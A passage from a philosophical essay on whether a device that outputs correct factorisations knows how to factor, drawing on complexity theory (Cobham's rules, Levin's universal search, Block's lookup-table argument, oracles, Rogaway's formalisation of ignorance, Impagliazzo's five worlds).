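- If two functions are efficiently computable, so is applying one after the other, and so is computing both and pairing the results.
- If a function is efficiently computable and never makes its input longer, then we may repeat it about as many times as there are binary digits in some number k that we already have.

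The smallest set of functions that satisfies these rules is exactly the set computable in polynomial time, although none of the rules involves machines or running times.

The main restriction is the repetition rule. If k is a million, the rule allows 19 repetitions, because halving a million 19 times brings it below 2. Trial division isn't permitted because the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the input. We can get more repetitions by first making k longer, from n digits to n² and then n⁴, which allows any fixed power of n but no more. The ban on lengthening is also needed, because squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so squaring it n times would produce a result about 2ⁿ times as long, which is too long to write down.

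Most functions on the whole numbers lie outside this set, because only countably many can be built from the rules and there are uncountably many in total. Factoring may or may not lie outside it too, since nobody has proved that it has no efficient method.

Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. One is that an agent who already knows how to compute everything in the set could never learn a new algorithm. He replies that people may have a latent ability without knowing it, either because they don't know a suitable algorithm or because they know one and don't realise what it computes. For example, primality testing could always be done in polynomial time, but nobody could be said to know how before someone found a method and proved that it worked. So the proposal still needs an account of how people know about algorithms, but it can already explain some ignorance. If factoring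 has no efficient method, that is why people who know arithmetic don't know the factors of large numbers.

Another objection is that one question belongs to many families, as 432150 belonged both to the large numbers and to the large numbers ending in 0. Aaronson answers that a person must know a fast algorithm for some family and also recognise that the question belongs to it. This seems right, but recognising that a question belongs to a family is propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is so. The know-how was supposed to come first, yet a person needs some propositional knowledge before using it to answer even one question.

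The remaining objection concerns finite cases. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can play chess perfectly on an n × n board. But perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and fixed numbers make no difference under Cobham's rules, however large they are. The rules therefore can't explain why someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't know how to play it perfectly. Aaronson replies, as he does about algorithms that take n^10000 steps, that such cases are rare. He thinks complexity theory handles the problem of logical omniscience well in one limiting case, where the questions grow without bound, but he doesn't claim to have solved it.

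### Known primes

A person can sometimes specify an answer exactly without knowing it. Aaronson's example is the largest known prime, which was 2^43,112,609 − 1 when he wrote and has about 13 million digits. By July 2026 that prime ranked seventh in PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes*, and the record was 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Luke Durant found the new record on 12 October 2024, according to GIMPS (2024), a volunteer project that searches for primes of this form.

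Nobody needs to have read those digits for the number to count as known. It seems enough that the expression picks out exactly one number and that someone has proved it prime. By that standard, anyone can break the record by naming "the first prime after 2^136,279,841 − 1." That phrase also picks out exactly one number, which is prime by definition. We can even write a program that is certain to find it, and calculate an upper limit on its running time, because there is always a prime between any number above 1 and its double.

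Mathematicians would not accept the new record. According to Aaronson, this is because we have an efficient algorithm that takes k and prints the digits of 2^k − 1, but no comparable algorithm that provably prints the first prime after it. The obvious method is to test one number after another. This is easy for k = 7, where 2^k − 1 is 127. We reject 128, 129 and 130, and stop at 131. Each test takes polynomial time, so whether the method is efficient depends on how many numbers we might have to test.

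Near the current record, primes are about 94 million apart on average, so the search would probably end after a few hundred million tests at most, but no one can prove that it would. Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between consecutive n-digit primes never exceeds roughly n², which would make the search efficient. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed, is known to give only a limit of about n × 2^(n/2). For the current record, that limit is a number with more than 20 million digits. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge claimed a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, written with the help of an AI system. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team of mathematicians had called the proof correct while other checks continued. Even a correct proof would not make the next prime known in this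 way, because the limit is too large to guarantee an efficient search.

If Cramér's conjecture were proved, "the first prime after 2^k − 1" would describe a known prime by Aaronson's criterion, even before anyone had printed one of its digits. The algorithm for finding that prime would be the same and just as fast, and only what people could prove about it would change. So whether we know how to find something seems to depend on what we know about our method as well as on how well the method works.

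### Universal search

The hardest case for step 5 is an algorithm that may be efficient without anybody knowing it. In the two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin states without proof that every problem with efficiently checkable solutions has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and a small added term. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot thought readers had missed this theorem in their excitement over the rest of the paper. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that the theorem did not impress his teacher, Andrei Kolmogorov.

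The algorithm is now known as universal search, or Levin search. Any program is a string of binary digits, so we can list all programs in order. Universal search runs all of them side by side on the given instance, checks everything they output, and stops as soon as some output passes the check. Most of the programs are nonsense, but this doesn't matter because their outputs fail the check.

Since there are infinitely many programs, they can't have equal shares of the running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple schedule in which program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those remaining, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 3 runs on every eighth step, so if it can factor a number and have the result checked in 1,000 steps, the whole search will take about 8,000. In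 the standard version, a program's share depends on its length. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time, and the total time is at most

2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its output).

This holds for every program p that solves the instance, so in particular it holds for whichever one makes the total smallest.

The factor 2^l(p) doesn't depend on the instance. If some program solves the problem in n³ steps, universal search takes a constant times n³, plus a constant times the checking time, so it is also efficient by the theorist's definition. But every extra bit in the program doubles the constant. For a program 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, the constant is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, universal search would need about 40 trillion years for each step of the program. A serious factoring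 program is thousands of bits long. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether such methods can avoid this exponential dependence on program length.

Satisfiability is the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Such a choice is called a witness, and every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. If P = NP, some program efficiently decides whether a formula is satisfiable. We could use that program to find a witness by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each whether the rest of the formula can still be satisfied. Universal search would then find witnesses efficiently too. Anyone can write universal search today as a short program. If P = NP, that program already finds a witness for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, although nobody can name the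 method it would rely on.

Unsatisfiable formulas are harder because they have no witness to stop the search. Even so, Gasarch (2018) points out that we could write a program now that, if P = NP, decides satisfiability in polynomial time with only finitely many mistakes, all on unsatisfiable formulas. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because every number has a factorisation we can check. Universal search therefore factors efficiently if any method does.

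An algorithm that makes only finitely many mistakes may still be useless in practice. *P NP need not give SAT algorithm* (2018) gives another algorithm, due to Marzio De Biasi. Given a formula of length n, it looks for the first program shorter than log log n bits that correctly decides every formula up to length log log n within a time limit. It then runs that program on the given formula. As n grows, the tests get stricter, and each faulty program that comes before a correct one eventually fails. But the algorithm considers a 100-bit program only if the formula is longer than 2^(2^100) symbols, so its finitely many mistakes could include every satisfiable formula that anyone will ever write down.

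Levin doubts that the constants in universal search have to be so large. He observes that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they may contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He asks whether every algorithm for a problem like satisfiability can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of instances. Nobody knows, so universal search shows what is possible in theory, but whether it could ever be useful remains open.

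### Where the know-how would be

Suppose an efficient method for factoring exists but nobody has found it, and the box runs universal search on a machine fast enough to make the search's constant-factor slowdown manageable. The box then prints correct factors of new numbers. It follows from step 5 that something in the box embodies knowledge of how to factor.

The search itself is one candidate for knowing how to factor. Its code contains a multiplier, a primality test and a procedure for listing programs. We could make it solve satisfiability instead by replacing only the multiplier and primality test, which check the answers. So only this check is specific to factoring, and a pupil who can multiply and test for primes can already do it. If the search counts as knowing how to factor, then knowing how to solve a problem in NP is little more than knowing how to check an answer to it.

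The search does better than Susie, though. It resembles a version of Susie who watches Joe's face and tries every habit she has until he winces. She would annoy him on purpose, and we might well say that she knew a way to do it, by trying everything. The search also has an algorithm that answers an unlimited range of questions in polynomial time, which is close to what Aaronson takes many everyday claims about know-how to mean. He could reply that nobody who has the algorithm knows it is efficient, but their ignorance doesn't clearly limit what the system can do.

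Another candidate is the program whose output passes the check. For a long number, this might be a real factoring method, and then it is natural to say that the program contains the know-how. But the successful program can differ from number to number. For 8051, it could be a very short program that just prints 83, and nobody would say that such a program knows how to factor. A program that just prints a factor of RSA-260 would need about 430 bits to store it, so for numbers like this a general method has the advantage if it is shorter than that and reasonably fast. Even then, the search keeps no record of which program succeeded or why it worked, and it starts from nothing on the next number. The system contains the successful method beforehand only in the sense that every possible program is on its list.

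Hutter's variant of universal search comes closer to what an intellectualist wants. It starts from any correct method, even one as slow as trial division, and searches through mathematical proofs. When it finds a proof that some program always gives the same results as that method within a stated time, it adds the program to a list. It runs whichever listed program has the best time limit for the current input. Apart from the time spent computing the limits and a fixed start-up time, it takes at most five times as long as the limit for the best such program. The start-up time more than doubles with each extra bit in the proof, which makes the system impractical. But unlike ordinary universal search, it contains a proof that its method is a way to factor.

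Anyone who can divide can factor any number by trial division, given enough time. We would say they know how to factor 8051 but not RSA-260, and the reasonable-time condition explains why. Universal search satisfies that condition in theory if an efficient method exists, but it could easily be as impractical as trial division for the numbers people want to factor.

A defender of step 5 can therefore require that the system solve the problem fast enough in practice. The inference began with a box that factors numbers hundreds of digits long, and universal search is very unlikely to do that on any machine we could build. But then know-how depends on hardware, and the same code would lack it on our computers but have it on computers 2^100 times faster. Anyone who finds that implausible has to require something besides ability, such as knowledge that the method works, and then step 5 no longer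 follows just because the box solves the problem.

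## Correct answers from stored tables, luck and oracles

Universal search is slow, but it works out its answers. Step 3 of the inference is meant to exclude systems that instead look up stored answers or guess correctly. The best-known example of a system with stored answers is an imaginary machine that holds conversations.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He had in mind the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a very large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. Block's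 machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster." Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so even knowing everything it does and would do in other circumstances doesn't settle the question.

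People write every program, but Block says a machine could still show intelligence of its own if its programmers gave it general methods of learning and problem solving. He therefore does not think his argument denies intelligence to all machines. But if the table machine makes a pun, someone on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other, so his games are no evidence of his own intelligence.

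Nobody could build Block's machine. He mentions a rough count of 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a more economical version, a branching tree with one stored reply to each remark. He estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words could still make about 10^367 different remarks at each turn. For an hour of roughly fifty exchanges, he calculates a tree of about 10^17,500 nodes. (Fifty turns at that rate would give 10^18,350, but neither tree would fit in the universe.) Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and sending information. His *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarizes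 the answer as a few seconds at most.

Block thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. But step 3 concerns a box that someone has actually built, so there it matters whether a table could fit inside.

### A table of factors

A table for factoring would list every number up to some limit, with its smallest prime factor beside it. The entry for 8051 is 83. The box divides 8051 by 83, gets 97, and looks that up too. The entry for 97 is 97 itself, so 97 is prime and the box has finished.

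For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, the table needs about 1.8 × 10^19 entries. At 8 bytes each, they take up about 148 exabytes, which would fill more than seven million 20-terabyte drives. That is impractical but possible. For numbers of up to 2048 binary digits, a common size in RSA encryption, the table needs about 3 × 10^616 entries. McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is about 10^20 times smaller than a proton. Even with one entry in each cubic Planck length, the table would need about 10^431 universes.

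A dishonest builder could store only some of the entries. Suppose the box has room for 10^20 of them, and a tester multiplies two random primes of 1024 binary digits each. There are about 10^610 such products, so the chance that this one is stored is about one in 10^590. At this size, a tester who picks the primes in private can dismiss stored answers after one correct answer. For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, no amount of testing would rule out a table, because the box has room for all of them.

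The apparent skill at factoring needn't belong to the box or to its builder, although Block's remark about the programmers suggests that if the box doesn't know how to factor, whoever filled the table must have known. The builder can fill the table by writing 2 beside every even number, then 3 beside every multiple of 3 that is still blank, then 5, and so on through the primes. For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, this takes about 6 × 10^19 steps, or two thousand years at a billion steps a second, but the builder never takes a number and looks for its factors.

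One could instead distinguish the systems by their behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of what it says, rather than how it works inside. Factoring boxes also differ in what they can do. The number 2^64 + 1 has 65 binary digits, so the smaller table has no entry for it, while a trial-division program would find its factor 274,177 without any change. Block considers a similar objection, that people with unlimited memory and no distractions could keep up a conversation of any length, while his machine would run out of strings. He accepts this, but points out that we can't describe people in those ideal conditions without saying something about their inner mechanisms. Likewise, we are saying something about how a box works when we say that it could factor longer numbers if it had more memory.

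Storing the answers counts against knowing how to factor much more than it counts against knowing the factors. Most people know that 7 × 8 = 56 because they memorised it, and we still count that as knowledge. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who agree with Block, observe that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this comparison treats the part of the machine that does the looking up as if it were a person consulting a book. The table is part of the machine too, and ordinary computers also work by looking up what to do next. He is right that we should judge the whole system, but including the factoring box's table adds only answers, so we still haven't found a method for factoring.

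### Lucky guesses

A box that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about one chance in a million of getting twenty in a row right. If the questions call for a witness, even one correct answer can be too improbable to attribute to luck. For example, if only one assignment of 100 true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, a random guess finds it with probability 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31. A machine that had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3,000 of finding it.

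These odds are misleading if someone chose the box because of its record. Among a million coin-tossing boxes, there is a better than even chance that at least one gets all twenty questions right, and its next answer will still be a coin toss. Testing the chosen box on new questions solves this problem.

The odds are also misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. About one in 1,400 numbers with 2048 binary digits is prime. If a tester picks twenty of these numbers at random and asks whether each is prime, a box that always prints "no" has a 98.6 percent chance of getting all twenty right. The box has no table and its success isn't much of a coincidence, but it doesn't solve anything. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3 unless the tester chooses questions that a fixed reply would often get wrong, for example by including as many primes as composites.

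### What a small, fast solver must contain

A box that fits on a desk and factors 2048-bit numbers in a second can't contain the full table, which would be fast to use but impossibly large. It can't be using trial division either, because even though the program is tiny, it could take about 10^308 divisions. To be both small and fast, a solver has to exploit some pattern in how numbers are related to their factors.

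A counting argument makes this more precise. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits. But there are about 2^(3 × 10^616) ways to fill a table with a yes or no for every number of up to 2048 binary digits, so programs of that length can reproduce almost none of these tables. If one of them gets a whole table right, this is possible only because the correct answers follow a pattern. Being fast as well means that the program doesn't simply define the answers and search through every candidate. (There are intermediate cases, such as a program with a short stored hint for each input length, which theorists call advice.)

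Several people have used such considerations to defend a link between behaviour and intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to consider an amended definition under which a system that replies sensibly is intelligent only if it averts such an explosion. David Dowe and Alan Hájek later proposed that a program taking the Turing Test should also have to be reasonably small, so that it must compress information about the world.

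Block answers that Dennett's amendment concedes his main point, because it takes account of how the system works inside. He also thinks the amendment faces a dilemma. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify as intelligent, since human thinking may only postpone that growth long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some economical version of Block's own machine might qualify. Factoring gives some support to the first half of this dilemma. The number field sieve is inefficient by the theorist's definition, but it can factor far larger numbers than trial division can, and it would be strange to say that it contains no more know-how than a table.

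He also describes a machine that avoids the explosion but that he thinks is arguably not intelligent. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body, calculates how they all move, and prints what you would have typed. A longer conversation only requires solving the same equations more times. Block admits that his argument about this machine is incomplete. If it simulated a mathematician factoring a number, it would have to reproduce every step of the mathematician's reasoning in some form. That makes it harder to deny that the machine contains know-how somewhere, although we might credit that know-how to the simulated mathematician rather than to the machine.

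Aaronson points out that, under the compactness reply, two programs could behave identically and yet only one might be sentient. The program that used a reasonable amount of time and memory would be sentient because of its efficiency, while the giant table would not be. He says that this flatters his pride as a complexity theorist, but he is reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter.

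Step 5 requires only know-how, not sentience, but compactness doesn't guarantee even know-how. The buggy sorting program that always prints prime factors could be as small and fast as any factoring program. We can infer that it contains a structure suited to factoring, but anyone who thinks know-how requires an intention or an understanding of the method will deny that the program knows how to factor.

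Aaronson uses the table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Any conversation between people is finite, so some table, and therefore some program, could reproduce it. Penrose responds to this kind of point by saying that a computer could also be right by pure chance, against enormous odds and without any understanding. Aaronson thinks Penrose would do better to claim that any program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length. Nobody has compelling evidence for this claim, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it at present. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Even if someone found such a program by luck, its answers would not be lucky guesses.

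### Whether a table can inherit know-how

McDermott thinks philosophers have been too quick to call Block's machine stupid. He first rules out Block's way of filling the table. If an actor hid behind the machine and typed its replies, everyone would call it cheating. McDermott then imagines a huge crowd of actors who record a reply to every possible next remark just before the judge makes it, then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree in advance. He sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. Block sees a difference, because in his machine the judge's words never reach the people who thought up the replies.

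McDermott's alternative begins with a program that models a person well enough to have whatever beliefs and other mental states a program can have. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, could turn this program into a table without changing its behaviour. The compiler adds a branch for each remark the judge might make, works out the program's reply, and stores it there. It repeats this for each later remark until only a list of instructions remains, each of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that." McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program loses its intelligence, so he argues that if the original was intelligent, we can't simply assume that the table isn't.

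The same procedure would turn trial division into a table of factors. For each number up to the limit, the compiler would find the smallest factor by division and store it, so all the dividing would happen during compilation, before the user asks a question. McDermott calls the compiler's steps mindless, but in the conversation case they include working out the model's reply to every possible remark. If the model has mental states when it replies, this looks very much like the rehearsal by actors that he ruled out. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't help him much either, because a person can go bald without any one hair making the difference. Each step does a little more of the solving in advance, until the system can no longer factor a number missing from the table.

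A table might also arise by chance, without anyone having done any work. Block says that a conversation table produced by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent than one that people wrote. McDermott agrees that almost all chance-made tables would lack mental states, since they would print gibberish. But he won't rule out mental states in a table that could pass the Turing Test, because it might be identical to the optimised version of a person's mind. A chance-made table of factors poses a simpler problem for the inference, because it would answer every question in its range correctly even though nobody had ever calculated the answers. Asking it more questions could never reveal that it arose by luck.

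### The sealed oracle

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing imagined an oracle that could answer questions no machine can settle. He said nothing about what it was, except that it could not be a machine. Complexity theorists also use oracles for problems that machines can solve, such as factoring. Suppose a factoring oracle in a sealed case always gives the right answer. Does it know the factors of 8051?

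In a mathematical proof, an oracle is just a function that pairs each instance with its answer, together with permission to consult it. Asking whether it knows those answers is as odd as asking whether the square-root function knows any square roots. A physical oracle could contain a fast algorithm, an enormous table, a cable to another solver or, for small numbers, a mathematician working by hand. Each of these might give only right answers, but we would say different things about what they know. Stipulating that an oracle answers correctly guarantees the reliability in step 1 but gives us no reason to accept step 4 or step 5.

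We know the imaginary oracle is right because we defined it that way. A user with a sealed box can't assume the same, but can check the factors it prints. McDermott imagines a table that would be useful in the same way, because it prints a proof or a counterexample for every mathematical conjecture of interest. If the printing takes more than an hour, the user adds "Hour 2" to the question and gets the next part. He also imagines a table for the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, but a finite table could hold the right answers for all programs of reasonable size. McDermott says that without proofs, nobody could know that the table's answers were right.

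A single answer from a halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in order and stop if it finds one that isn't, so the conjecture is true exactly when the program never stops. If the oracle's answer is that the program stops, the user could in principle confirm this by running it, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. If the answer is that it never stops, running it can't confirm this. The user might believe the conjecture because the oracle has been right before, but wouldn't know why it is true.

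How far a user should trust a box's track record depends on which questions it was tested on. If a box gets one in a thousand questions of some kind wrong, a test of 3,000 random questions of that kind has about a 95 percent chance of catching an error. But the user can test only questions whose answers they can check, and the box might do worse on the others. Interactive proofs let a user check some answers they could never work out themselves, provided the box can also answer the follow-up questions.

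The table of factors is better evidence than the oracle against inferring knowledge from right answers, since we know everything that happens inside the table and none of it is factoring. An oracle could be described as an empty case that gives right answers simply because of a law of nature. If such an oracle is logically possible, then by Block's standard it might seem to refute the claim that right answers require knowledge by definition. But a philosopher who thinks that know-how is just a reliable ability will say that the empty case knows how to factor. The example gives them no reason to change their mind, because it includes no account of how the answers come about.

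We also can't conclude anything about real boxes from the empty case unless we have some reason to think that one of them works that way. A user who can't open the case can at best narrow down the possibilities by working out what a device of that size could compute in the time it takes to answer.

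## What it means to call a problem hard, and what that assumption proves

According to step 2 of the inference, the box solves a hard problem. The meaning of "hard" determines whether the box's success shows that it did any solving.

"Hard" can't describe a single instance of a problem, however large, because a short program can print the answer. A program that prints the two factors of RSA-260 is a few hundred characters long. It was just as short and fast before September 2026, although nobody could have written it then.

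### Programs that nobody can write

Cryptographers face the same difficulty with hash functions. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 160 bits for SHA-1. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same output. Software often signs the short output instead of the message, so someone with a collision could get one message signed and attach the signature to the other. A hash function is collision resistant if finding a collision is infeasible.

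Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, says that when people call it hard to find a collision in SHA-1, meaning two inputs with the same output, they mean that no efficient program that outputs one is "known to man." They can't mean, he points out, that no such program exists. There are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 binary digits but only 2^160 possible outputs, so at least two of these strings share an output, and a short program that contains such a pair can print it immediately. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* interprets the claim about a newer function, SHA-512, in the same way. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision for SHA-1, so anyone could then write such a program, even though the function hadn't changed.

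The traditional remedy is to define a large family of hash functions and give the attacker one at random, so that one stored pair is no longer enough. This resembles the move from the instance 8051 to the problem of factoring. Rogaway objects that the remedy doesn't fit practice, because the American standards agency NIST specified one function, SHA-1, and never indicated that it had chosen SHA-1 at random from a family.

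Rogaway proposes changing the theorems. A typical security theorem has the form "if there is an effective way to attack this protocol, there is an effective way to find collisions." For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, since there is always an effective way to find collisions. Rogaway replaces "there is" with "you know." To prove the new statement, a cryptographer has to give an explicit procedure that turns any attack into a collision finder.

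His simplest example is a signature scheme that hashes each message before signing it. Suppose a forger obtains signatures on messages of their choice and then produces a valid signature on a new message. If the new message's hash matches the hash of an earlier message, we have a collision. If it matches none, the forger has signed a hash that the real signer never signed, which breaks the underlying signature method. So the proof shows anyone who can run a successful forger how to break either the hash function or the underlying signature method.

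A theorem of this kind concerns what people can do now. If a method of forging signatures would give us a way to factor huge numbers, and nobody learns to factor them for a hundred years, the signatures are safe for that long, even if a fast factoring program exists in the abstract. Rogaway also gives a stronger form, in which the attacker need only "possess effective means," such as a sealed device whose workings they don't understand.

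Step 2 also depends on what "factoring is hard" means. If it means that no fast program of reasonable size can factor 2048-bit numbers, then an ordinary computer that factors fresh numbers of that size in a second can't exist, and finding one would refute step 2. If it means only that nobody knows such a program, then such a computer can exist, and its success suggests that it contains a method we don't know.

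### Hard at worst and hard on average

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances that some random process produces. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) emphasises how much the two can differ. A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy on nearly every instance that arises in practice.

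A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on most instances. Finding one factor of a random whole number is an example. About 73 percent of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a box that tries only those three divisors would succeed on most random tests, but it would fail on almost every product of two random 1024-bit primes. A tester who sees the box answer only typical instances therefore needs to know that typical instances are hard, not just that the worst ones are.

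"Easy on average" is awkward to define. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on all but one in 2^n inputs, and 2^n steps on the rest. Its average is about n + 1 steps. But a second procedure that takes the square of that time on each input averages about 2^n steps. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem, and Impagliazzo gives an equivalent version that is easier to follow. In his version, the algorithm receives an instance and a tolerance δ, such as 1 percent. It never gives a wrong answer, it gives up on at most a fraction δ of instances, and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ.

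A looser definition lets the algorithm answer wrongly on a fraction δ of instances instead of giving up. In 1995 Impagliazzo didn't know whether the two definitions are equivalent when the question is whether all of NP is easy on average. The difference matters for knowledge because an algorithm that meets the stricter definition has an internal state that marks its failures. A solver that prints witnesses can also detect failures by checking them, but it can't check a "no" this way.

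### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo describes five worlds, any of which might be ours as far as anyone has proved. He illustrates them with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy supposedly added the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In this version, Gauss's teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he has to find a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards. His position is much like that of someone testing a box.

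In **Algorithmica**, P = NP, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check. Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, add that for any efficiently computable function, anyone could efficiently find an input that gives the required output. Step 2 would then be false for factoring and every other problem in NP. Impagliazzo assumes the inhabitants know whatever efficient algorithms exist, which sets aside the puzzle about universal search.

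In **Heuristica**, NP contains hard instances, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that would take him more than a month. A tester who picks questions by any quick random process would almost never pick a hard one, so the box's perfect record would be unremarkable even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Real problems could still be difficult in Heuristica, because they often arise from earlier solutions. If solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem, each problem takes three times as long to solve as the one before.

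In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that are hard on average, but he can't solve them either, because Pessiland has no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. If Grouse had a procedure that turned random digits into a problem and its answer, Gauss could work back from the problem to the digits and use them to get the answer. A tester could still check any witness that the box printed. But if the box printed nothing, the tester often couldn't tell whether the box had failed or the problem had no solution.

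In **Minicrypt**, one-way functions exist. Grouse picks a secret x, computes f(x) and asks Gauss for any input that gives this value. Gauss cannot feasibly find one, but Grouse can reveal x. The inference assumes this sort of test. Multiplying two random primes is a natural candidate for f, and inverting it means factoring the product.

In **Cryptomania**, two people can also agree on a secret by exchanging messages that everyone hears. Grouse and his favourite student could talk in front of the class and end up with a problem that they can both answer but Gauss can't. Impagliazzo thought this world was closest to ours because RSA encryption seemed secure. However, he called the existence of such cryptography "fragile at best."

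The favourite student is a problem for step 4. He correctly answers a question that is fresh and hard on average, but he hasn't solved it. Grouse supplied the answer in messages that the other students heard but could not interpret. So the hardness that makes a box's answers impressive can also hide how it received them. To rule this out, a tester would have to keep the box from communicating with anyone who knows the answer.

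### Deciding and finding

Questions in NP ask whether a witness exists, but the box prints the witness itself. For satisfiability, the two tasks are almost equally easy. Suppose an oracle answers only yes or no, and has told us that we can make all four of these statements true together:

- x or y
- not x, or z
- not x, or not z
- not y, or z

1. We ask whether the statements can still all be true if x is true. The second would then require z to be true and the third would require it to be false, so the oracle answers no, and we make x false.
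2. We ask whether they can all be true with x false and y true. The oracle answers yes, so we make y true.
3. We ask whether they can all be true with x false, y true and z true. The oracle answers yes, so we make z true.

Three questions give the whole assignment for three variables, and a formula with n variables needs n questions. This works because fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula, which is another instance of the same problem. Theorists call such a procedure a self-reduction. We can check the final assignment by putting it into the formula, so we don't have to trust the oracle.

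The procedure needs an oracle that is right about every formula that comes up. A solver that is right only about typical formulas might fail, because the shortened formulas may not be typical. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, lists the equivalence of deciding and finding among the basic facts that become surprisingly subtle for typical instances. Impagliazzo cites a result by Shai Ben-David, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Michael Luby that reduces finding to deciding on average, using a more careful argument than the one above.

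An efficient algorithm can decide whether a number is composite without finding a factor. Years before Lu found the factors of RSA-260, anyone could confirm in well under a second that it was composite. Asking whether other numbers are composite doesn't obviously help to find a factor. For 8051, a useful next question is whether it has a divisor between 2 and 45, but that isn't a question about whether a number is composite. A box that correctly answers every question about compositeness may therefore know that 8051 has factors without having any way to find them.

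### Short tables for every length

Step 3 rules out storing an answer for every instance, but a box could instead store an advice string, a short hint shared by all inputs of the same length. P/poly is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve with advice whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to compute the advice.

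For inputs of 100 binary digits, a full table needs 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, while an advice string of length n³ has only a million digits. Advice can also be far shorter and not be a table of answers at all. For example, one widely used test of whether a number is prime is always right for numbers of up to 64 binary digits if it stores just twelve numbers, the primes from 2 to 37. A collision for each output length would also be advice, so when Rogaway considers hash functions with longer and longer outputs, he allows only attackers that use one program for every length.

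Richard Karp and Richard Lipton asked in 1980 what would follow if short advice were enough for every problem in NP. Their answer involves the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP. In an NP problem, the question is whether a witness exists. At the next level, the question can be whether something exists that passes a test for every possible challenge, such as a smaller circuit that gives the same output as a given circuit on every input. Higher levels have longer alternations of "there is" and "for every."

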